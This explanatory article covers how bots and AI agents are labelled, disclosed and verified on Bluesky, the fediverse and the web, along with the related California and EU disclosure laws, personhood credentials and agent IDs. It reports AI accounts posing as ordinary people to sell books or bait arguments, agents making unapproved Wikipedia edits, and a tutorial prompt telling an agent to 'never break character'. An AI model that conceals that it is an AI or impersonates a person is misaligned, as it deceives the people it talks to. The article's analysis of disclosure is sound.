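AT Protocol's *Labels* specification defines these fields. The first is the format version. The source (src) is the labeler, and the subject (uri) is what the label applies to, in this case a whole account. For a label on a single post, the subject would be the post's address. The value (val) is a short word or phrase, such as "spam". The next field is the creation time reported by the labeler, which nobody verifies by default. Ben could also add an expiry date.

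The labeler creates the signature by converting the label's other fields to a standard binary form, hashing the result, and signing the hash with its private key. A service that receives the label checks the signature against Hive Watch's public key. This confirms that Hive Watch issued the label, but not that Ben is right about Clover.

Ben can't easily express doubt in a label, because the specification advises against confidence scores. But he could define separate labels for possible and confirmed bots. If he changes his mind, he publishes the label again with a field that cancels it. This withdraws the accusation but doesn't certify that Clover is human.

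A self-label is simpler. Clover's owner adds a value to the account's own profile:

```json
"labels": {
  "$type": "com.atproto.label.defs#selfLabels",
  "values": [{ "val": "bot" }]
}
```

A label that an owner puts on their own profile needs no separate signature, because the signature on the account's data already covers the profile. The owner can remove the label by editing the profile. Ben can invent labels, but according to AT Protocol's developer guide *Labels*, owners can use only values that the protocol defines for everyone.

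### From a label to the screen

Alice can subscribe to Hive Watch in the Bluesky app about as easily as she can follow an account. After she subscribes, her app lists Hive Watch in each request for posts, and Bluesky's app view attaches any labels Hive Watch has published about those posts or their authors. According to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, each request can include up to ten labelers. The app always includes Bluesky's own, so Alice can choose up to nine others.

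What Alice sees depends on Ben's definition of the label and on her own settings. Ben decides whether the label covers a whole post, only its images or nothing, and whether it comes with a danger warning, a neutral notice or neither. He also chooses a default setting, which Alice can change to "hide", "warn" or "ignore". If the label covers nothing and has a neutral notice, "warn" leaves Clover's posts readable with the notice attached. "Hide" removes them from Alice's feeds. People who don't subscribe to Hive Watch see no difference.

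Alice has less choice about Bluesky's own labeler. She can adjust many of its labels but can't unsubscribe without switching to another app. An app's developers can make particular labelers and labels mandatory, according to bnewbold.net. Blacksky, a project that serves Black users, applies its own moderation service automatically in its web app, while people who use Bluesky's app get it only if they subscribe.

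If Clover is really a shy newcomer, she can appeal to Ben. But an appeal is a kind of report, and Bluesky doesn't require labelers to accept reports. The company that runs an app view can block a labeler completely, but that also removes the labeler's correct labels. Clover's main protection is that few people may subscribe to Hive Watch.

### How Bluesky opened labeling and added a bot label

Bluesky (2024) announced on March 12, 2024 that outsiders would be able to run labelers that week. It also released Ozone, the software its own moderators used. It gave the example of a labeler that hides pictures of spiders. Bluesky argued that no single company could moderate well for every country and culture, though everyone using its app would still get the company's moderation as a foundation.

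Running a labeler was hard on volunteers. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) reported that the two biggest moderation labelers closed in June 2024. One of them, Aegis, mainly served LGBTQIA+ and marginalized users. It shut down after people criticized its moderators' behavior and said it had applied labels improperly.

Undeclared bots were a visible problem by the end of that year. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* described accounts that replied to strangers' posts with polite objections, apparently to draw them into arguments. Their purpose was unclear, since Bluesky did not pay people for attracting an audience. One observer suspected that somebody was testing software to rent out.

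Owners who wanted to disclose their bots had no standard label to use. Bluesky's older guide listed five values for self-labels, none of which meant "bot", and warned against adding many more because of "the aggressive policing culture that can form around self-labeling". An AI agent called Central put the labels "ai-agent" and "automated" in its profile, but according to astral100, Bluesky's app did not display them.

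In version 1.119.0 of its app, Bluesky added a badge for automated accounts and a setting for owners to label their own accounts, according to its release notes. APKMirror's *What's new in Bluesky 1.120.0* (2026) dates version 1.119.0 to March 19, 2026. The newsletter Bluesky Directory (2026) relayed the company's announcement that the label would appear on both profiles and posts.

An account gets the badge when its owner declares it a bot, regardless of how quickly it posts or whether it uses a language model. AT Protocol's tutorial *Build an Agent* teaches developers to add the label with a few lines of code as "a best practice", then shows them how to build a fortune teller that uses a language model to answer anyone who mentions it. The model's instructions include "Never break character", so users who ask the agent whether it is a machine might not get a useful answer, but the badge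 would identify it as one.

### A proposal to name the operator

The badge shows only that an account is automated. In January 2026, two months before the badge appeared, an AI agent called Penny (penny.hailey.at) proposed a more informative disclosure. Penny's proposal, *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, describes a public record that every agent would keep in the same place in its account, so that any app could find it. Penny based the proposal on a record that another agent, Kira, had already published.

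The record must state that the account is an AI, name the person or organization responsible for it, and list what it can do, such as posting or following people. Penny recommends but does not require the name of the language model and the agent's purpose, limitations and degree of autonomy. The three degrees are "supervised", where a person approves every action; "semi-autonomous", where the agent acts alone within set boundaries and a person is available to oversee it; and "autonomous", where the agent operates with minimal human intervention.

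Penny's sample record describes a semi-autonomous agent that runs on Claude and cannot send private messages. Its operator reviews any report before the agent submits it. These details, especially the name of someone to contact, would help a moderator much more than a badge.

However, the agent makes all of these claims itself, including the operator's name. The degrees of autonomy are also vague, since an operator who checks on an agent once a week could honestly choose either of the last two. Penny accepts that dishonest operators can get around the system, and mainly hopes to help trustworthy agents stand out. One suggested remedy is for a labeler to message the named operator and publish a label if that person replies.

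Penny preferred a record to labels partly because labels seemed to need an outside labeler. Bluesky's badge doesn't need one, but it can't include an operator's name. astral100 counted at least four competing disclosure formats and reported that the protocol's developers had begun adding official record types for agents. Until app developers agree on one format, most readers may never see an agent's disclosure, even if it includes everything Penny asks for.

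### How many bots use the label

About 59% of the agents astral100 had tracked were using the bot label around May 2026. astral100 is itself an AI agent that uses the label, and it acknowledged that the labeler it was developing gave it an interest in arguing that voluntary labels are not enough. In its post, astral100 did not give the number of accounts or explain how it found them.

The real share of labeled agents is probably lower, because declared agents are easier to find. If astral100 had tracked 100 agents, 59 of them labeled, and missed another 100 undeclared ones, the true figure would be about 30%. A single operator can also change the result a lot. The Dead Internet Collective runs 82 openly declared AI accounts, according to astral100, so a small sample that included them would mostly measure one group's policy.

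There seems to be no independent count to compare this with. Profiles are public, so anyone could count the accounts that use the label, but calculating the share of bots that use it also requires the number of undeclared bots, which nobody knows.

In May 2026, a Bluesky user documented a group of accounts that posed as ordinary people, including a nurse with a cat and a divorced father who liked hiking. The accounts chatted with each other about daily life and illustrated it with AI-generated pictures. One picture showed a nurse's uniform sitting upright with nobody in it. None of the accounts had a bot label. One of them sold AI-generated books on Amazon, and astral100 concluded that the group existed to advertise the books.

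An account called Curation Lab used the label but still annoyed people. It searched for posts with art hashtags and offered the artists formulaic criticism every two minutes, while its website sold passes for digital collectibles. It told someone who had posted a photographer's portrait of Frida Kahlo that the "lighting could be more dramatic". Another bot, which posted about worker cooperatives, described itself as autonomous in its profile text but lacked the label. Readers who opened the profile would know it was automated, but software that looks for the label would miss it.

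Asking owners to add the label worked in one of three reported cases. A volunteer, surfdude29, asked several undeclared accounts to add it, and astral100 reports the outcome for three. One added the label within hours. Another kept posting about 142 replies a day without it, and the third, which had more than 5,000 followers, kept posing as a woman with progressive politics. Three accounts are too few to give a rate, and all three had started out undeclared.

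### What Bluesky's own labeler looks for

Bluesky's own labeler reaches everyone who uses the company's app, so it could do far more about undeclared bots than a volunteer's labeler could. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected all 18.3 million labels that Bluesky's labeler published in 2025, before the bot badge existed. About 15.7 million were on posts and 2.4 million on accounts.

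The researchers could still retrieve the posts for 10.7 million of these labels. About 94% of those labels concerned sexual content or nudity, and less than 1% were for spam. The 13 kinds of label also covered rudeness, threats, self-harm and similar problems, but none marked an account as automated.

To find out how much of this work was automated, Singh and colleagues measured the time between a post and its label. The typical delay was 8.4 days for "rude" but only a few seconds for pornography, too short for a person to have reviewed millions of images. Label types that the researchers classified as mostly automated made up about 94% of the total. Bluesky (2026) reports a similar figure, with automated systems applying 95.34% of the company's labels in 2025.

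The researchers also read 1,000 labeled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Of 1,000 random posts, they judged 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labeled only six of those. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the share that Bluesky labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. All six were in categories that software handles. Moderators mostly see reported posts, so they can easily miss a rude reply that nobody reports. For the same reason, they would miss an undeclared bot that people enjoy talking to.

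Bluesky does act against bots in other ways. In 2025 it automatically put a temporary "needs-review" label on about 370,000 accounts to slow spam attacks and similar abuse. It also removed 3,619 accounts it suspected of belonging to influence operations, most of them apparently linked to foreign states. Users sent 62,770 reports about bots and 2.49 million about spam. Bluesky introduced more detailed reporting categories late in the year, so many earlier complaints about bots are probably in the spam total.

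### Who acts when the label is missing

A third-party labeler can apply labels where Bluesky doesn't, but under tighter rate limits. quilling.dev's *AT-Proto Label Services* lists these limits as 5 labels a second, 5,000 an hour and 50,000 a day, and says Bluesky's own labeler is exempt. The figures come from one developer, and Bluesky's *Rate Limits* doesn't mention any limits for labelers.

If these limits are right, an outsider could not label as much as Bluesky does. Bluesky's labeler averaged just over 50,000 labels a day in 2025, and must have published far more on busy days. Users wrote about 3.9 million posts a day, and under the limits a volunteer could label at most 1.3% of them. The limits matter less for identifying bots, because one label can cover an entire account. Hive Watch could label 40,000 fake beekeeper accounts within a working day, but 200,000 would take four days,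 which could be too slow during an attack.

A bigger obstacle is that few people subscribe to the labelers. astral100 lists several that deal with AI accounts. Skywatch Blue, which labels accounts it suspects of inauthentic behavior "Fully Automated Luxury Reply Guy", had about 7,859 subscribers, or roughly one for every 5,500 Bluesky users. Another, Hailey's Moderation, labels only agents whose owners ask for it, and checks each one by hand. A third had shut down because of false positives.

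Subscribers to Skywatch Blue may get a useful warning, but everyone else sees an unmarked account. To change that, Bluesky would have to apply the label itself or suspend the account. It already suspends spammers and impersonators. However, Bluesky only recommends the bot label in its documentation, so a missing label alone does not give moderators a clear reason to act.

The evidence is often available, because anyone can download an account's complete public history on the AT Protocol. surfdude29 used this history to investigate the account that posted 142 replies a day. Of its 3,265 posts, 58% were replies made in the same second that the account liked a post and followed its author. astral100 complained that Bluesky had taken no action against this account or the one posing as a progressive woman.

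Amebo, a clearly labeled bot, answered questions at a 2026 conference for AT Protocol developers. Bluesky suspended it on its first day without giving a reason and later restored the account. astral100 sees this as proof that declared bots run a greater risk than hidden ones. That is possible, since moderators can find declared bots more easily, but one unexplained suspension is weak evidence. The incident could still discourage other owners from using the label.

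astral100 proposes giving undeclared bots a disadvantage that declared ones don't have, such as showing their posts to fewer people. This would give operators a reason to use the label. It would also make mistakes more costly for people who write like bots, and Bluesky would need a way for them to appeal. At present, an operator who hides a bot risks little more than being asked to stop.

### The law in California and the European Union

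Two laws require some operators to disclose their bots. California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. It prohibits misleading that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. Operators can avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously disclosing that the account is a bot.

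The Act defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. The definition applies whether or not the account uses AI. An account that a person and a program share about equally would fall outside it.

The duty belongs to the person using the bot, so a volunteer who merely runs the server has none. The ban appears to cover a deceptive sales bot even on a Mastodon server with 300 members, because it uses the word "online", which covers any public website or app. This is broader than the Act's term "online platform", which is limited to those with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States.

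Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader because it does not depend on an intent to deceive. Its main disclosure duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Anyone who provides an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The only exception relevant here is when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

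A "provider" is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. Someone who does this for free is still a provider, and publishing the program as open source doesn't remove this duty. The Act calls people who use a system "deployers", and exempts individuals who do so for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Other deployers must disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

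A hobbyist's position therefore depends on who built the agent. If Alice writes her own program around a language model and lets it talk to people on Bluesky, she may well be a provider, even though she does it for fun. If she runs an agent that somebody else supplies, the supplier probably has the main duty. The table applies both laws to some simple cases, assuming that the bots reach people in California and the EU and that nobody discloses that they are bots.

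| Case | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A script posts train delays | No violation, because it deceives nobody | No duty, because a fixed script is not an AI system |
| A hobbyist's homemade AI agent chats about bees and poses as a person | No violation, unless it tries to sell something or influence a vote | Probably a violation by the hobbyist |
| A company's AI agent poses as a beekeeper to sell a hive sensor | A violation if it deceives buyers about what it tells them | A violation by the agent's provider |
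| A volunteer's server hosts these accounts | No duty for the volunteer | No duty, unless the volunteer also provides an AI agent |

Bluesky's badge might not be enough to comply with Article 50, because it marks an account as automated without specifying whether it uses AI. A script that posts train delays has the same badge as an agent that converses with users. Other apps may not display the badge. A careful operator would also write "AI agent" in the profile and have the agent disclose that it is an AI in its first reply.

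Neither law requires Bluesky to find bots that their operators haven't declared, but the company could apply such a rule country by country if a government imposed one. It already runs separate labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to meet local legal demands. Each applies to anyone connecting from its country, and users can't turn it off. Singh and colleagues found that these labelers issued only 115 labels in 2025, nearly all to hide posts or accounts.

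Violating Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. California's Act sets no penalty of its own, so a case would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair competition. Under either law, the authorities would first have to find out who runs the bot. If the operator hosts the account on a private server, Bluesky may not have an email address to give them.

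## Proving a person, an operator or an agent, 2024 to 2026

Bot flags and labels require trusting the owner or a labeler. An owner can also offer proof that strangers can check for themselves, and the easiest thing to prove is control of a website.

### Control of a domain

Suppose Alice keeps bees and has a website at alice.example. To verify it on Mastodon, she adds its address to her profile and puts a link like this on her site:

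```html
<a rel="me" href="https://oak.example/@alice">Mastodon</a>
```

If Mastodon finds that link when it fetches the page, it shows a check mark beside the address. An impostor can put Alice's address in a fake profile but can't add the link to her site, so the fake profile gets no check mark. Anyone with a web page can use this method, which requires no documents or central authority.

On Bluesky, a domain can serve as the username. Every account on the AT Protocol has a permanent identifier, called a DID, which stays the same when the owner changes usernames. The username, or handle, is a domain name. Under the specification atproto's *Handle*, the handle and the DID must point to each other. Suppose Ben's app wants to check the handle eff.org, which belongs to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group:

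1. The app looks up a text record at _atproto.eff.org in the DNS. In the example in mackuba.eu's *atproto in practice identity* (2026), the record contains `did=did:plc:lr36xv2l64jwtnyoaqem6z2z`.
2. The app fetches the public document for that DID.
3. The app checks that the document gives eff.org as the account's handle.

The DNS lookup prevents others from claiming to be eff.org, and checking the document prevents anyone with a domain from pointing it at the foundation's account and making the account appear under a name the foundation never chose. Instead of editing DNS records, domain owners can put the DID in a small file at a fixed address on their website.

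Under NIP-05, an optional Nostr extension, Alice's signed profile gives a name such as alice@oak.example. Ben's app fetches a file called nostr.json from a fixed place on oak.example, finds the entry for "alice", and compares the public key there with the key that signed the profile. A match shows that whoever runs oak.example gave that name to that key.

An AI agent can pass all three checks, because they only require someone to edit a web page or a DNS record, and software does both routinely. An operator can register one domain for roughly $10 a year and create forty handles under it, each for a different invented beekeeper. Mastodon's check doesn't require a domain, since it accepts a page on a free hosting site. Spammers exploited the same weakness in email by buying domains and setting up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly.

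The check is more useful when readers already know the domain. If a railway's bot posts delays under the railway's domain, passengers can see who is responsible for it, and an impostor can't copy the handle. With an unfamiliar domain, readers learn only that the same party controls the account and the website.

### Who can give out Bluesky's badges

By April 2025, more than 270,000 Bluesky accounts used their own domains as handles, but users had asked for a more visible sign of authenticity. Bluesky (2025) therefore introduced a blue badge for accounts it considers "authentic and notable". It also let some organizations, called trusted verifiers, grant badges. The New York Times, for example, can verify its own journalists, whom it is better placed than Bluesky to identify. Tapping a badge shows which organizations granted it, and users can hide all badges.

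Organizations can apply to become trusted verifiers, but Bluesky chooses them, as the newsletter *ATmosphere Report* pointed out. Bluesky's moderators also review each verification. The protocol lets any account publish a statement that another account is genuine, but an app shows a badge only if the statement comes from a verifier it trusts. Another app could choose different verifiers.

A badge protects well against someone who impersonates a journalist. It does little for an ordinary beekeeper, who is authentic but not notable. It also does not show who writes the posts, since a verified journalist can let an agent run the account.

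### One credential per person

Domains and badges don't limit how many accounts one party can open. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a credential that would set such a limit. It proves that its holder is a real person who has received only one from that issuer, without revealing who the person is. Economists had made the theoretical case for such an identifier in 2001. Adler and colleagues thought AI had made it urgent, and their design relied on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

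Suppose Clara gets a credential from her country's tax office. The office checks her tax number and confirms that it has not already given her a credential. It keeps as little information as possible, perhaps only a note that the holder of this tax number has enrolled. Her phone stores the credential, which expires, so Clara has to prove from time to time that she is still the one using it. A different issuer might ask for a passport, scan her eyes or rely on people who know her.

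When Clara joins a server, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential and has not used it on this server before. To check the second part, the server needs to recognize her if she comes back, but only there. World ID, the largest system of this kind, did this with a number that World's developer documentation calls a nullifier. In simplified form:

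pseudonym = H(secret key, name of the service)

H is a hash function, so the same key and service always give the same pseudonym, but nobody can recover the key from the pseudonym. Clara never shares the key. The issuer's public list contains only a value derived from it, and the proof shows that she computed the pseudonym from a key that matches some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.

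Clara's phone might produce the result 7f3a for oak.example and c219 for elm.example (real results are much longer). She joins oak.example as "heather" and elm.example as "quietbee". If she tries to open a second account on oak.example, her phone produces 7f3a again and the server refuses. If the two administrators compare their records, they find two unrelated numbers. The tax office can't connect the accounts either, even if it works with the administrators, because it doesn't have her secret key.

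Then heather insults other members, and the moderators of oak.example ban her and keep 7f3a on a list. Clara comes back the next day with a new email address and a different internet connection. These changes would get her past an ordinary ban, but the server finds 7f3a on the list and blocks her, and it still doesn't have her name.

Clara can go on using elm.example, where nobody knows that quietbee is the person banned from oak.example. That is fair if the ban was a mistake or concerned a rule that only oak.example has. It also means the servers cannot share a denylist of banned people, so each server's moderators have to find out about Clara themselves.

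This is a bigger problem on the fediverse than on a single website. The fediverse has more than 20,000 servers, and an operator could use one credential to open an account on each. The servers could agree to count as one service and all get the same number from Clara's phone, but their administrators could then connect heather with quietbee. Elm.example would also have to trust oak.example to check credentials, because a dishonest administrator could skip the check and still send posts to other servers.

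Adler and colleagues would let a website allow more than one account per person, for instance three unconnected accounts per credential. They also prefer several issuers to a single one, even though each additional issuer lets everyone get another credential. If oak.example accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, a determined person could open five accounts. They consider this acceptable because it avoids a single powerful issuer, and five accounts are still far fewer than an operator can open with free email addresses.

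### World ID in practice

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the World project. A person gets World's full credential by looking into an Orb, a football-sized device that photographs the irises. Several of the researchers who proposed personhood credentials, including Adler and Hitzig, were then at OpenAI. An employee of Tools for Humanity, World's developer, contributed to their ideas. They write that their paper does not endorse World ID or any other system.

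World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. It reported about 17.9 million in April 2026, about 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, said in a July 2026 press release that more than 18 million people had been verified by an Orb. It also put World's wider network at 39 million people, including some who have never visited an Orb.

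Growth has slowed considerably. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* puts the total at 17.5 million around the end of 2025, so it rose by little more than half a million in the following months. World's target is a billion. Tools for Humanity cut staff in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026).

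More companies are accepting the credential, however. In October 2026, Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, adopted World's technology, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). On a Zoom call, a blue badge shows that a participant is human and the person they claim to be. This goes further than a personhood credential, which is meant to keep the holder's identity private. Tinder lets users show that a real person is behind a profile.

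On October 16, World made a separate World ID app available in more than 150 countries, but users still need an Orb to get the "Proof of Human" credential (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). Without an Orb, they can use a quick check by phone or confirm details such as their age from a government document. A Mastodon administrator who required Proof of Human would therefore exclude most people, at least for now.

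The government of British Columbia issues a similar credential, and Polkadot, a blockchain project, offers several levels of proof, from possession of a unique device up to full personhood. Polkadot gives each user a different alias for each app. A server that required only proof of a unique device would be easier to join, but an operator could open more accounts by buying more phones.

### Rented credentials, exclusion and the power of issuers

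People can sell or lend their credentials. When Thailand's data protection authority acted against World in November 2025, its secretary-general described a suspected scheme to hire people to have their irises scanned for others' benefit. The report doesn't establish whether anyone used those credentials to open fake accounts, but it suggests that an operator could find willing sellers.

Adler and colleagues expected this and warned of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand their accounts to bots. They proposed regular re-authentication and a limit on accounts per credential. World has a defense of this kind on Zoom, which uses the person's phone camera to compare their face with the encrypted record from the Orb. That makes it hard to use a rented credential without the original holder nearby. It wouldn't help much on a server that checks only at sign-up, since the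 holder could hand over the account afterward.

A limit still makes renting credentials more expensive than opening accounts with email addresses. A company that wanted forty fake beekeepers on one server, and could rent credentials for $20 each, would have to spend $800 and find forty people. If moderators banned all forty accounts, the company would have to find forty more people. Adler and colleagues claim only that credentials reduce the scale of deception. A person could still let an agent run their one verified account, and moderators would have to judge it by its behavior.

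Lost credentials create another opening for abuse. Until 2026, a World ID depended on the phone its owner had used at the Orb. An upgrade replaced this with an account that people can recover and use on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Honest users need recovery, but Adler and colleagues point out that if people can too easily cancel a credential and get a new one, the issuer may be unable to enforce its limit. The upgrade also introduced single-use nullifiers, which World described in its Business Wire announcement as stronger protection for anonymity. To make bans last, a server would still need something that stays the same when a banned person applies again.

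Many honest people can't easily get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep one. Adler and colleagues recommend that websites require credentials only for extra features, not for basic access, and they hope credentials could help people who have no digital identity. But they concede that readers may start to discount anyone who hasn't verified, which would put pressure on people to get a credential even where it is optional.

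Iris scans have drawn the most opposition from regulators. Thailand's authority found that World had not obtained proper consent and ordered it to delete data from 1.2 million people, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). World paused its scans there and planned to challenge the order in court. Regulators in Colombia and the Philippines ordered it to stop, and Indonesia suspended it temporarily, according to heise online's *Data protection violation*. World's operator in the Philippines replied, "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data", as quoted in BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Thailand's deletion order, unless World and the Thai authority disagree about whether the encrypted data derived from an iris counts as biometric.

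Adler and colleagues don't require biometrics, and their design prevents websites and issuers from linking a person's accounts, even by working together. Websites can still track visitors in other ways, such as by recognizing their browsers. People who wrongly believe that a credential reveals their name may also stop speaking freely. A dishonest website could exploit this confusion by asking visitors to upload a passport, supposedly to renew their credential.

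An issuer could also secretly create credentials for people who don't exist, and a hostile government that issued credentials could refuse them to its critics. Adler and colleagues sensibly suggest independent audits, publicly available source code and a choice of issuers, but a volunteer who runs a server of 300 people can't audit an issuer. Such volunteers would probably accept whichever credential most of their members already had, which would favor the largest issuer.

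### Credentials for agents

A personhood credential is of little use to an operator who wants to run an agent openly. Suppose Alice has an agent that answers questions about hive diseases, and the people who run oak.example are willing to host it if someone takes responsibility for it.

Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that AI systems carry identifiers, especially where they handle money or contact real people. They recommended only limited experiments. For example, a service could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in. An allowlist of agents would be stricter than anything they proposed.

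*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the unsettled questions of when an ID should reveal the user behind an agent and whether a stranger who knows the ID should be able to contact the agent. The answers matter because an attacker could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives AI contributors to scientific papers a permanent number and a public page. The page names the agent's language model and human operator, much like the disclosure records proposed on Bluesky. A central registry makes such a record easier to find, but the operator's name is only as reliable as the registry's check on it.

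In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues put more emphasis on permission. They describe a signed authorization that lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and what that user has allowed it to do. They compare this with how people already let apps read their calendars.

Alice's authorization might allow her agent to post in oak.example's beekeeping group until the end of the year, but not to send private messages. The server would check her signature, then refuse any private message from the agent. If the agent gave dangerous advice about pesticides, the moderators would know whom to contact, and Alice could withdraw the authorization. However, someone would first have to confirm who Alice is. An operator who wants to stay hidden can also have the agent sign up as a person instead.

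World offers a more private version called AgentKit. A person delegates their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it without revealing who that is, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* lists Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw among the agents it supports. OpenClaw ran TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia's administrators blocked in March 2026.

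If TomWikiAssist had carried such a proof, Wikipedia's editors would have known that a person was behind it, but not whom to ask about its edits. They could still have refused that person's next agent if the proof showed the same pseudonym for all of the person's agents. World makes a similar argument for limiting purchases and requests per person, since the number of agents can keep growing while the number of people is finite.

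Companies are also working on shared formats. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated its system for agent identity and delegation to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards group (DIF, *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*). Until servers and agents settle on one format, an agent may have a valid credential that some servers can't read.

### Signed web requests

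The Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a simpler method, Web Bot Auth, for agents that visit websites. Website owners currently recognize many bots by their IP addresses or by the name that a bot gives for itself. Anyone can copy a name, and several companies may use the same cloud provider's IP addresses. The current proposal, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works much as DKIM does for email:

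1. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes that web address.
3. The website fetches the keys from the address and checks the signature.
4. The website decides what to do with the request, and can apply its own limits, allowlist or denylist to the address.

The provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because websites tie its reputation to its address rather than its keys. The Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies for this kind of identification after it found unapproved edits by agents.

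A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a user authorized the request. An operator can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognize them.

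The September 1, 2026 version is a working group draft, not yet a standard, and expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. A companion draft from June, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which providers can publish more information about their agents.

Fediverse servers already sign what they send one another, but the signature proves only which server sent a post, not whether a person or an agent wrote it. Web Bot Auth wouldn't automatically change that. If an agent has an account on oak.example and signs its requests, oak.example can recognize it. But elm.example receives the agent's posts from oak.example, so it never sees the agent's signature. Oak.example would have to pass the information on, for instance in the account's profile. In the forum discussion *Multi-agent Systems and ActivityPub*, one participant asked for a clear mark in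 every agent's profile so that people could block the agent or keep its posts out of training data. The bot flag is currently the closest equivalent.

### Vouching and invitation trees

Some communities ask a member to vouch for a newcomer. Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, admits people only by invitation and publishes a tree that shows who invited whom. Unlike the shared weekly code at the Mastodon server Wandering Shop, a personal invitation leaves a record of the inviter. If a newcomer spams, the moderators can check the other people that member invited and take away the member's right to invite more.

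The tree is especially helpful against an operator with many accounts. Suppose one fake beekeeper gets an invitation, and every account may invite two others each month. The operator could have 3 accounts after one month, 9 after two and 81 after four. A limit on invitations therefore doesn't stop the growth for long. But all 81 accounts are in one branch, so moderators who find three or four of them know where to look for the rest. The operator can avoid this only by persuading many unrelated members to send invitations.

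Open-source projects have a similar problem, because AI tools let people submit plausible but poor code changes with very little effort. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool he made for his own project, Ghostty. The project keeps a public list of people whom its maintainers have vouched for, and the software can automatically close contributions from anyone else. Maintainers can also denounce someone, which puts that person on a denylist. Projects can use each other's lists, so a contributor trusted in one may not have to earn that trust again in another.

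Vouching suits a project with a few maintainers who know what good work looks like. It is less suitable for a server where people come to chat, since a newcomer may know nobody there. Careless members also weaken it, as when 288 people on Advogato certified a fake Richard Stallman. Vouching also doesn't establish that a newcomer is human. A maintainer might reasonably vouch for someone whose contributions are good but all come from an agent. The guarantees that Fediseer collects apply vouching to whole servers rather than individual members.

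### When people pose as agents

Moltbook, a social network that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in January 2026, had the opposite problem. It was meant for AI agents to post and comment while people watched. An agent registered through Moltbook's programming interface and received a secret key for posting and a link for its owner. The owner claimed the agent by posting a code on X. This connected the agent to an X account, but that account may belong to a bot or to someone with many accounts.

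In February, the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook had about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents per owner. One of its researchers had an agent register 500,000 accounts, because Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration. Moltbook also had no way to check that an AI had written a post. A person with a key could post under an agent's name by sending a message directly to the programming interface.

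Wiz also found that a misconfigured database exposed the agents' secret keys, so an outsider could have taken over any agent. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem. Until then, even a correct link between an agent and its owner didn't prove that either of them had written a particular post. Some of the agents' most widely shared remarks, about secret languages or plots against humans, may therefore have come from people having fun or advertising something.

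Better security would not keep all human-written posts off a network for agents. The network could set a puzzle that software can solve in a second and a person can't, but a person could have a program solve it and then type the post. Someone can also tell a genuine agent exactly what to write. A website can test what an applicant can do, but a person with a computer can do nearly anything an agent can.

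1F916, a newer forum for agents, doesn't try to keep people out. It has no accounts and identifies each participant by a cryptographic key. Rheingold (2026), a writer on online communities, shared its front page on Mastodon in August. According to the page, nothing stops human visitors from posting by hand.

The table compares what each method proves when it works as intended.

| Method | Is the account automated? | Who is responsible? | Is it one of many? | Does it behave well? |
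|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain check | No evidence | Whoever controls the domain, who may be anonymous | No evidence, since one domain can serve many accounts | No evidence |
| Bluesky badge | No evidence | A person or organization that a verifier recognizes | Little evidence | No evidence |
| Personhood credential | No, because a person can hand the account to an agent | A real person, but not which one | Limits accounts per person on each service | No, but makes bans last |
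| Agent ID | Yes, if the agent uses it | The operator, if the issuer checks | Only if IDs name the same operator | No evidence |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes, if the agent uses it | A specific user | Shows which agents act for the same user | Shows what the agent may do, not what it will do |
| AgentKit | Yes, if the agent uses it | A real person, but not which one | Can link one person's agents on a service | No evidence |
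| Web Bot Auth | Yes, if the agent signs | Whoever controls the web address | Links requests from one address | No, but lets a website keep a record |
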